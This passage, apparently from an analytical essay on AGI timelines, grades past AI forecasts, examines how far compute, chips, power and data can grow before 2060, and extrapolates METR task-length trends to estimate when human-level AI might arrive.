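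More recent surveys also give later dates than public statements do. AI Impacts found that survey medians are roughly a decade later than the dates similar people volunteer in public. A reasonable first correction, for public statements only, is to add about ten years, which would move a predicted date of 2035 to about 2045.

The predictions differ by a century or so, so many of them must be badly wrong. AI Impacts points out that the distribution as a whole can still be informative. The disagreement is also a reason to spread probability over more years than any one confident expert would, which puts more probability both on the next few years and on the years after 2060.

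### Forecasts that were too cautious

Forecasts of test scores can be checked within a few years and often come with probabilities, so they are much easier to grade. The largest graded set comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions in earlier tournaments, mostly on short-term political and economic questions. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*).

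The organisers have graded the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI systems went on to do:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
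| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four outcomes that surprised the superforecasters all depended on how fast language models improved, so their forecasts were closer to one bad miss than to four. Multiplying the four probabilities they gave yields about 1 in 32,000, but that would be the chance of seeing all four outcomes only if they were independent. If a single cause lay behind all four, the chance could have been as high as the smallest of the probabilities, 2.3%.

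The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. So the forecasters were not sceptical about all new technology, and adding optimism to all their forecasts would have made some of them worse. On forecasts two or three years ahead, individual participants also failed to beat an algorithm that just extended the current trend.

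The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys scientists, economists, people in industry and superforecasters, has since provided more forecasts to grade. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports the panel's late 2025 forecasts of the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

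The five-year forecast failed within weeks, but a reader's comment on the post makes the miss look less dramatic. The test set had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% meant five correct answers. At the time of the survey, the four leading systems had solved one problem each, covering three different problems in total. GPT-5.2 added only two more. With so few problems, one good result can match several years of forecast progress.

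In spring 2026 the panel also forecast how high AI "time horizons" would be by the end of the year. These are published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and the version used here is the length of the longest programming tasks that a system completes with 80% success, measured by how long a skilled person needs for them. The longest time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, METR reported a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The increase over those 18 days was more than four-fifths of what the median expert expected by December. The public's median was already too low, though the final errors won't be known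 until the year ends.

Individual forecasters have made the same kind of error. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster scored their own January predictions and found that the one for time horizons already looked too conservative by early March. They had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal. They at first thought this prediction was wrong, but found on a closer look that the case was ambiguous. Predictions without numbers are often hard to grade, even when the forecaster is trying to be fair.

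Year-ahead forecasts are generally not very reliable. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The 48% hit rate is hard to interpret without knowing how likely each event seemed in advance, but it suggests that even close observers are often surprised within a year.

### AI 2027, which ran ahead of events

The AI Futures Project made the opposite error. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which a leading company fully automates coding and then reaches superintelligence, both in 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the same group, estimated how fast each measure had moved compared with the scenario, so a measure that moved half as fast scored 0.5. Because seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, the group averaged within categories before combining them, and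 found that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A plain average of the 15 would have given 75%.

Forecasters sometimes overestimate benchmark scores. The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, at 85% in mid-2025, but it was actually 74.5%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a public survey run by the website AI Digest, whose respondents also overestimated scores on this test. They predicted 88% by the end of the year, and the actual score was 81%. The scenario slightly underestimated OpenAI's annualised revenue, which reached about $20 billion rather than $18 billion.

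The group's score on time horizons depends on which of its paths is used for comparison. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central path from its model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the path on its published graph, which contained an error.

The group graded the scenario again in August. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that reality is moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace and uses 75% as a working figure. The increase from 65% doesn't show that progress sped up, because the group had dropped the old mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 compute predictions. It counted public attention to AI as its largest error, and China had not consolidated its AI projects as the scenario described. The group graded its own work in both rounds, although it published the individual predictions for others to check.

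An outside grader reached a similarly mixed verdict on *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner that predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) lists three major predictions as on track, four as open or too early to grade, and one as clearly wrong, the prediction that open-source models would fade.

At 65% of the planned pace, a year of the scenario takes about 18 months. Progress would have to slow to about 8% of the planned pace to delay the scenario's superintelligence past 2060, and no published grading is close to that low. The weakness of this calculation is that it relies on the scenario's assumption that progress will continue all the way to superintelligence. If progress stops before then, the measured pace could stay at 65% until just before it stops.

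### Why the two records disagree

Forecasters can predict benchmark results too late and still predict AGI too early. A benchmark measures a narrow skill that developers can work on directly. AGI has to match people across all cognitive work, which takes every important skill, so it arrives only when the last of them does. If AGI required ten independent abilities, each with a 90% chance of arriving by some date, the chance of having all ten by then would be only about 35%.

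The tournament's superforecasters seem to have expected AI to pass demanding tests well before it could replace human labour. Hadshar reports that their median date for an "advanced AI" was 2060. To qualify, a system had to pass four tests, including a two-hour conversation with a judge trying to expose it as a machine. In a later survey, they gave only a 13% chance that AI able to replace human labour fully, or to transform the economy as much, would exist by 2070. They had less reason to think hard about this second forecast, since the survey offered no reward for accuracy. But the two forecasts differ so much that a large error about the tests need not imply an equally large error about AGI.

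Armstrong and Sotala offer a second explanation by distinguishing "grind" from "insight". Grind is progress that comes from more work and money, and people predict it fairly well. Insight is progress that depends on unexpected new ideas, and it is harder to predict. Mathematicians, for example, seldom even try to predict when someone will prove a famous conjecture. Moravec treated AGI as grind, assuming that enough computing power would produce it. Treating progress as grind is more often safe when forecasting next year's benchmark scores than when forecasting AGI, because if a system is already improving on a test, the basic method is known to work.

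A 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, falls between the two records. It refined Moravec's approach by estimating the compute needed to train something like a human brain, and its median forecast was 2050. That date is far off, but people can already check some of the inputs. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes Scott Alexander's retrospective, which found that Cotra was close on spending and hardware prices but badly wrong about algorithms. She had assumed that they would improve by about 30% a year, while Alexander puts the true rate at 200%. Over five years, efficiency would grow 3.7-fold at her rate and 243-fold at his, a 65-fold difference.

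Her estimate came mainly from a study of how quickly the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, had fallen. Davidson's prior used the same finding to convert research into compute. Alexander thinks her estimate was wrong because matching AlexNet was an easy task, on which researchers had already made most of the simple gains, while frontier AI is a hard one with much more room to improve. So one long-range forecast of AGI contained the same error that the benchmark forecasters made, and correcting it makes the predicted date earlier. Nobody has been able to check whether the amount of compute in the forecast would produce AGI at all, which is the other half of the calculation.

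The AI Futures Project considers the record of brain-based forecasts surprisingly good, partly because Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted around 2000 that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s. Those dates have not come yet. The predictions look good because many forecasters now give similar dates, which is much weaker evidence for the method than a correct forecast would be.

### What carries over to a 33-year forecast

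Very little of this record tests forecasts made decades ahead. The tournament's resolved AI questions covered less than three years. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts for calibration among the field's main weaknesses. Short-range accuracy may also be a poor guide to whose long-range forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and their beliefs about the risk of global catastrophe by 2100. A similar comparison for AGI dates might give a different result.

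One question about AGI will resolve in 2030, when the organisers will check whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If Bostrom affirms it, both groups will have been far too cautious about general AI as well as about benchmarks. If he doesn't, both will look sensible, but so will almost anyone who expected AGI after 2030, so the result would be weak evidence about whether superintelligence will exist by 2060.

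Until then, it seems reasonable to use each record to adjust a different part of the forecast. The benchmark errors are a reason to expect faster progress if current methods are enough to reach AGI, but they are much weaker evidence about whether those methods are enough. Simon's and Moravec's predictions are relevant to that second question, because both men were capable and thought they could see the whole route, but were missing part of it.

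Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that current methods are enough, in which case the yearly chance of success is constant and the median wait is ten years. In the other 20% of cases, AGI needs a missing insight, which has a 60% chance of not being found before 2060. These invented numbers give a 20% chance of no AGI before 2060. If the forecaster shortens the median wait to seven years because of the benchmark record, that chance falls to 15%. If they then raise the chance of a missing insight from 20% to 30% because of the early failures, it rises to 21%.

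## How far compute, chips, power and data can grow before 2060

AI developers have improved their systems mainly by using more compute and better algorithms. Compute use and algorithmic efficiency have both grown too fast to continue at this pace until 2060, so forecasters have to estimate how much growth is left and when it will happen. If most of it happens by the early 2030s, AGI may be most likely to arrive then. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, progress will probably be slower after that, which raises the chance that superintelligence will still be missing in 2060.

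### How fast each input is growing

The compute used to train the most notable AI models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. The largest training run on its list, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 25 times as much as OpenAI's GPT-4.

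Most of that growth came from the 2.5-fold yearly rise in spending. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours last updated in October 2026, attributes the rest to yearly gains of 1.3-fold from chips' processing power and 1.3-fold from adapting chips to AI work. Epoch AI found that frontier training runs have also grown longer, by 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, partly because better algorithms appear before they finish. On current trends, developers will reach that limit around 2027. Without longer runs, fivefold yearly growth would drop to about 3.6-fold unless developers made up the difference with more chips.

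The computing power of the world's AI chip supply is growing more slowly than the computing power used in the largest training runs. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but the signs of this are not statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between chip generations. Training runs can outgrow the chip supply only while developers take a larger share of the chips or use them for longer, and both have limits.

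Spending has not slowed yet. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

The computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The record rose from the equivalent of 80,000 Nvidia H100 chips in August 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026, and Epoch expected SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee to reach 1.1 million in July. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* still listed Colossus 2 as the largest site in November. The last record-setting site on Epoch's June list is Meta's Hyperion, which is expected to reach 3.7 million by the start of 2028. That would lengthen the doubling time to about ten months, although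 developers may still add unlisted sites.

These sites use a lot of electricity. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 gigawatts (GW) of power capacity and cost $35 billion. In January 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* likened the total capacity of the world's AI data centres to New York State's peak demand. 80,000 Hours expects that, at current chip sales, AI chips will use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028. Another tenfold increase would take that to 40%.

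Algorithmic efficiency is the hardest input to measure. Genewein and colleagues cite the usual estimate of a threefold gain each year and a newer one of about sixfold, based on many benchmarks. Over five years, the two differ by a factor of 32. In the studies they cite, the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 a year, but cheaper hardware and competition explain part of that. The true rate of algorithmic progress may also be lower than these estimates, because some methods that save compute on small models may save much less on large ones. At a pessimistic rate of 1.5-fold a year, algorithms would add less than one order of magnitude in five years.

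### Epoch's four constraints

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until the end of the decade. At that rate the largest run in 2030 would use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. Epoch estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow:

| Constraint | Supply expected by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
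|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across a network of US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents for training | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | not applicable | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

For power, Epoch started from Meta's Llama 3.1, whose training used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, simpler arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and training to last three times as long, so power demand would rise only about 200-fold, to 6 GW. Epoch also expected American data centres to have 90 GW by 2030, of which other uses would take 60 GW. One company could put about a quarter of the remaining 30 GW, or 8 GW, into a single run, slightly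 more than the run would need.

That estimate assumes no extraordinary effort to build power stations. Developers could afford more of them, and the United States added a net 250 GW of gas power between 2000 and 2010. The grid is slower to expand. New transmission lines take about ten years, and the wait to connect a new power station has recently been about five years.

The bottlenecks for chips were packaging, which joins processors to memory, and the production of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch expected annual production of AI chips to grow by 30% to 100%. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100 equivalents, and under the median projection for 2030 there would be enough chips for a run more than four times that size.

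Data could run out sooner. Language models learn from tokens, pieces of text slightly shorter than a word. The largest known training sets in 2024 had about 15 trillion tokens, and the public web had around 500 trillion, about 30 times as many. Training is most efficient when the model grows in step with the data, so 30 times the data would support 30 × 30 = 900 times the compute, or about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Text alone would fall short of the 2030 target. Images and video might add another 400 trillion tokens, depending on how efficiently models can encode them. Epoch left out synthetic data, which AI systems generate, because the evidence for it was mixed.

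Latency is the delay caused by steps that must happen one after another. A model processes its training data in batches, and each batch passes through the model's layers in order. Larger models have more layers and need more data, so beyond some size a run cannot finish within nine months, however many chips a developer buys. Larger batches help only up to a point, after which each extra example teaches the model little. Epoch thought better networks between chips could raise this limit.

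Epoch concluded that 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would likely be the first limit, followed by chips. It mostly did not analyze whether anyone would pay the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

### How those assumptions have fared

The overall projection has held up so far. Training compute would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in late 2029 if it grew fourfold a year from Grok 4, released in July 2025. Single sites passed the bottom of Epoch's projected power range about four years early. *AI in 2030*, published by Epoch AI in September 2025, again found that growth in compute, investment, data and energy could continue to 2030. It listed investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely reasons growth might depart from the trend.

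Chip production has grown at close to the top rate expected. If each chip gets about 1.3 times as powerful each year, Epoch's projection implies that new computing power would grow 1.7- to 2.6-fold a year, and it has actually grown about 2.5-fold. But that growth has used up spare capacity. Epoch assumed that about 20% of the most advanced silicon wafers would go to data-centre chips. 80,000 Hours estimates that AI chips already take around half of the most advanced production capacity, so their share can double only once more before further growth depends on new factories.

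Epoch AI seems to have overestimated how much compute goes into a single training run. It assumed that one lab might own 10% to 40% of the world's AI chips and use 80% of them for training, or 8% to 32% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI later found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. A separate Epoch AI analysis found that AI power demand was split about equally between training, experiments and serving users. If a lab had 10% of the world's AI compute and used a third of it for training, it would be training with about 3% of the world's total. At current growth rates, that lower share would delay the largest runs by roughly 7 to 18 months. The delay could be shorter because labs can concentrate their chips on one run for a while. OpenAI's computing power has also grown about fourfold a year, while the world's roughly tripled in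 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

Reinforcement learning has made the data shortage less serious than it looked in 2024. A model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. The correct solutions can also be used to train the next model. 80,000 Hours thinks this largely solves the data bottleneck, and reports that reinforcement learning now uses most training compute.

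Reinforcement learning could expand very quickly only while it used a tiny fraction of a lab's compute. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that, in early 2025, labs said they could keep up that pace for only one or two years. Reinforcement learning also works best where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and programming. *Slowdown After 2028*, a post on LessWrong, raises the possibility that reasoning training mostly draws out abilities the model already had from its training on text, in which case the shortage of text would still matter. The mathematical results of 2026 make that less likely for mathematics, but they are weak evidence about work whose quality is hard to check.

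No one has come close to testing the latency limit, since even its lower end is 6,000 times the compute of Grok 4.

### Longer lead times

Larger investments also take longer to turn into compute. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from September 2025, estimated the delay at different levels of investment. A lab can rent up to $30 million worth of chips almost at once and buy up to $1 billion worth in about six months. A $3 billion data centre takes one to two years, and a site costing $10 billion to $30 billion takes two to three. At $300 billion, the lab would need new chip factories, which take four to five years. Overall, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the delay.

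These delays matter because investors are unsure of the returns. They are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, so they fund perhaps a tenfold step, see what it earns, and decide again. As lead times grow, they wait longer before each decision. In 2025 OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch expected longer lead times to delay this to about 2035.

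The evidence since then points to a smaller delay. OpenAI's spending is growing faster than before, at about threefold a year. When Epoch made the argument, it expected Meta's Hyperion data centre to pass 1.5 GW in late 2029 or 2030. By June 2026, it expected the site to hold 3.7 million H100 equivalents by the start of 2028. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, compared with the typical one to two years. Chip factory construction is harder to speed up, though, and the industry has not yet grown enough to have to wait for a new factory.

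### Five fast years and 28 slow ones

Spending on compute cannot keep growing at its recent rate until the late 2030s, even if nothing else limits it. If the cost of the largest data centre rose 2.5-fold a year from $35 billion, it would reach about $3.4 trillion in five years, or a few per cent of world output, and over $300 trillion in ten years, about three times world output. Eventually spending can grow only as fast as the economy, at perhaps 3% a year. Hardware performance per dollar doubles about every two years, or 1.4-fold a year, so compute would then grow about 1.45-fold a year.

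80,000 Hours reaches a similar figure from the supply of chips. Once AI chips take up nearly all advanced chip production, their output depends on how fast manufacturers can build factories, and those factories need lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Even at full capacity, ASML might support only 20% annual growth in world chip production from 2029. With chips becoming 30% more efficient each year, compute would grow by about 50% a year.

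Suppose that fast growth lasts from 2027 to 2031 and slow growth follows until the deadline:

| Period | Growth in compute per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Total orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2031 | 4- to 5-fold | 0.60 to 0.70 | 3.0 to 3.5 |
| 2032–2059 | 1.4- to 1.5-fold | 0.15 to 0.18 | 4.1 to 4.9 |

A slow year adds about a quarter as much as a fast one. *Slowdown After 2028* similarly estimates that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. Scaling that took about six years after ChatGPT would then take 20 to 25 years. The slowdown would probably be more gradual than the table suggests, and 80,000 Hours notes that the AI Futures Project expects a gradual one.

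### Why the yearly chance of success may peak around 2030

If AGI requires some unknown amount of compute, it is most likely to arrive while compute is growing fastest. 80,000 Hours concludes that the yearly chance of AGI will fall substantially if AI cannot contribute to AI research by 2028–2032.

The size of the effect is easy to work out if each order of magnitude of compute has the same chance of being the one that produces AGI. Davidson used a similar assumption when he counted increases in compute as trials. With a 20% chance per order of magnitude and 0.65 orders of magnitude a year, the yearly chance is 1 − 0.8^0.65, or 13.5%. When growth falls to 0.16 a year, the yearly chance falls to 3.5%. The table gives results for three invented values of the chance per order of magnitude:

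| Chance per order of magnitude | Yearly chance, 2027–2031 | Yearly chance, 2032–2059 | No AGI before 2060 | No AGI before 2060 if growth never slowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6% | 1.7% | 44% | 10% |
| 20% | 13.5% | 3.5% | 18% | 1% |
| 30% | 20.7% | 5.5% | 6% | less than 0.1% |

In the middle row, the slowdown raises the chance of no AGI from 1% to 18%. A forecaster who applies today's yearly chance of AGI to every year until 2060 will therefore greatly underestimate the chance that it doesn't arrive by then.

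The chances of AGI in the slow years still add up, however. The same row gives a 48% chance of reaching the end of 2031 without AGI and, if that happens, a 63% chance that AGI arrives in the following 28 years. If AGI doesn't arrive during the peak, its arrival by 2060 becomes much less certain, but still more likely than not.

The calculation treats the chance per order of magnitude as known. If it is uncertain, failure to reach AGI during the years of fast growth lowers the estimate, as under Laplace's rule. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance is equally likely to be 30% or 5%. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2031, the forecaster should then assign a 73% probability to the lower value. At the outset, this forecaster's overall chance of no AGI before 2060 is 37%. It would be only 27% if the forecaster were certain of a single value that gave the same chance of success by the end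 of 2031.

### How much the result depends on the assumptions

Changing one assumption at a time in the 20% case shows which matter most:

| Assumption changed | No AGI before 2060 |
|---|---|
| None | 18% |
| Fast growth ends after 2028 | 25% |
| Fast growth lasts until 2034 | 13% |
| Hardware stops improving in 2040 | 34% |
| New hardware doubles compute every year from 2040 | 9% |
| Algorithms keep improving threefold a year | 5% |

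AI revenue could extend the period of fast growth. The leading companies earn about $100 billion a year from AI, according to 80,000 Hours, and that revenue has grown more than threefold a year for over four years. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $10 trillion around 2030, just under a tenth of today's world output, and the companies could afford far larger clusters. High profits would also help to relieve shortages of chips and power. TSMC, which makes the leading AI chips, has invested only $150 billion over the past five years, and electricity is a small enough part of the cost of AI that developers could pay two or three times the current price. But revenue on that scale would probably require systems that can do most remote work, so the extra years of fast growth are most likely if AGI is already close.

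Fast growth could end early if revenue disappoints. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes an OECD scenario in which progress stalls by 2030. Possible causes include limits on compute and a large fall in investment. The scenario assumes that progress stopped after 2025, and AI improved too much in 2026 for that to be true, but the same causes could still stall progress later.

The calculation assumes that hardware performance per dollar will keep growing at nearly its current rate for another three decades. Genewein and colleagues report that it has kept up this growth for six decades, but energy could slow it before the next three are over. Epoch AI estimated that powering AI chips would cost 40% as much as the chips by 2030, twice the share in 2024, because chips are getting cheaper faster than they are getting more efficient. If the share keeps doubling every six years,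 power will cost as much as the chips by about 2038. After that, compute can grow little faster than energy efficiency, which improves about 1.28-fold a year. If compute grew at that rate, plus 3% a year for economic growth, over all 28 slow years, it would increase by 3.4 orders of magnitude, and the chance of no AGI would rise from 18% to 23%. Cheaper electricity or a new kind of chip would lower that chance, although a forecast shouldn't count on an invention that doesn't exist yet.

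Algorithms make the largest difference in the table. The row for algorithms uses effective compute, keeps the yearly chance at 13.5% during the fast years, and assumes algorithms keep improving threefold a year when compute growth slows. Genewein and colleagues calculate that even if investment stopped growing, better hardware and algorithms would make a fixed AI workload at least four times cheaper each year. After ten years, work that now costs $1 billion would cost less than $1,000. Many more people could then run experiments that only the largest companies can afford today.

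Algorithms probably would not keep improving at that pace without faster growth in compute, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Progress has also relied on a growing workforce. OpenAI, for example, grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in March 2025. If the number of AI researchers had to double every two years to keep progress steady, there would need to be 16,000 times as many in 2060 as in 2032, which is impossible unless AI does the research. 80,000 Hours estimates that if growth in compute and the workforce both slowed dramatically, progress that now takes two years would take five to seven. If algorithmic progress fell to a third of its current rate, the chance of no AGI before 2060 would be 15%, much closer to the original 18% than to 5%.

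*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) ties progress to compute even more closely. In its model, halving compute growth also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI can complete. In an illustrative forecast, slower compute growth delays AI that can do month-long tasks from 2029 to 2033. The model excludes the possibility that AI could speed up its own software research enough to make up for scarce hardware, which would weaken the whole case for a slowdown.

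A more basic objection is that breakthroughs may depend on how much research people do each year, not on how fast the inputs grow. Even on the slow path, labs in 2045 would have about 180 times as much compute as in 2031, so they could try far more ideas. 80,000 Hours observes that fundamental advances such as deep learning or the transformer, the design behind today's language models, have arrived roughly once a decade. At that rate there would be nearly three more on average between 2032 and 2060, and a 6% chance of none. But two or three cases are too few to establish a rate, and these advances came while compute and the workforce were growing quickly. Another advance also might not be the one that AGI needs.

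Assuming no major pause, 80,000 Hours roughly estimates a 40% chance that AI with transformative effects arrives in the next few years, a 30% chance that it arrives more slowly but before 2036, and a 30% chance of anything else. It warns that these numbers could easily move by 25 percentage points. If the yearly chance from 2036 onwards were 3.5%, as in the middle row of the earlier table, that last 30% would leave about a 13% chance of no such AI before 2060. At 1.7% a year, it would leave about 20%.

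## From capability trends to a date for human-level AI

To predict the date of human-level AI from growth in compute and better algorithms, a forecaster also has to know how much these improve AI and how capable AI must be to count as human-level. Some forecasters extend a trend in what AI systems can do. Others use comparisons with the brain to estimate how much compute human-level AI would need, or simulate how AI speeds up its own development. With current data, most of these calculations put human-level AI well before 2045. A forecaster asking whether superintelligence could still be missing in 2060 therefore needs to know how each calculation could be wrong.

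### Task length as a measure of ability

METR times skilled people on software and reasoning tasks, gives AI systems the same tasks, and fits a curve relating an AI's chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. Task length measures how hard a task is for people, so an AI with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

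The time a task takes people is a good predictor of whether AI can complete it. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), AI systems of the time almost always completed tasks that took people less than four minutes, but rarely completed those that took more than about four hours. METR suggested that AI agents struggle more with stringing many actions together than with single steps.

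| System | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | |

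The first four values come from METR (2026), which re-estimated 14 systems in January on Time Horizon 1.1, an enlarged set of 228 tasks. METR later corrected a modelling error, and the correction lowered recent values by up to 20%. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the figure for Opus 4.6, and the last value comes from METR's page of running results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

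The doubling time depends on where the trend line starts. Horizons have doubled every 196 days since 2019 (3.6-fold growth per year), every 131 days since 2023 (7-fold) and every 89 days since 2024 (17-fold).

The measured trend also depends on the choice of tasks. On METR's previous task set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new set raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and cut the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57%, which made the trend between them steeper. METR says it has no rigid rule for selecting tasks, so another new set could change the trend again.

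Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. For AI systems, difficulty hardly increased between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth since 2024 came from passing through this easier range. The easier range can't explain all of the growth, because the horizon also grew about 12-fold, doubling every 102 days, between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, which came a year apart and both had horizons beyond 30 minutes.

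Errors in the human times seem to affect the trend less than the individual time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how the analysis treats those times, and each variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A systematic error in the human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR used stronger people on harder tasks, the doubling time could also be wrong, but this possible bias remains untested.

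### From 16 hours to a working year

Suppose AGI requires a 50% horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, and the horizon stood at 16 hours in April 2026. The number of doublings still needed is

log₂(2,000/16) ≈ 7

At 89 days per doubling, seven doublings take 1.7 years and end in December 2027. At 196 days, they take 3.7 years and end around the start of 2030.

Neither date is very sensitive to the starting value. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 spans a factor of 12, or 3.6 doublings, which take 11 months at the fast rate and almost two years at the slow one. The required horizon is much more uncertain, because nobody knows what length of task corresponds to AGI. Still, raising it from one working year to a 40-year career adds 5.3 doublings, which delay the date by only 1.3 to 2.9 years.

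An exponential trend therefore gives a date after 2060 only if it slows greatly. To reach one working year as late as 2060, the horizon would have to double every 4.8 years, which is nine times the doubling time of METR's slowest trend.

A trend can also bend gradually. If the first doubling takes d days and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, then n doublings take

d(rⁿ − 1)/(r − 1)

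The table starts from 16 hours in April 2026 and assumes that the first doubling takes 120 days:

| Change in length of each successive doubling | One working year reached | A 40-year career reached |
|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter | 2027 | 2028 |
| No change | 2028 | 2030 |
| 10% longer | 2029 | 2033 |
| 20% longer | 2030 | 2040 |
| 30% longer | about 2032 | 2052 |
| 40% longer | 2034 | 2076 |

Small changes in curvature hardly affect the date if the requirement is a working year, but they move it by decades if the requirement is a career. A few years of noisy data cannot distinguish 20% from 40%.

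The trend could speed up or slow down. The AI Futures Project argues that it must eventually steepen, because an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. By contrast, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* attributes the recent speed to reinforcement learning and predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once that kind of training takes up a sizeable share of compute spending. According to 80,000 Hours, reinforcement learning already uses most training compute, so the slowdown should appear soon if this explanation is right.

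### Where the measurement runs out

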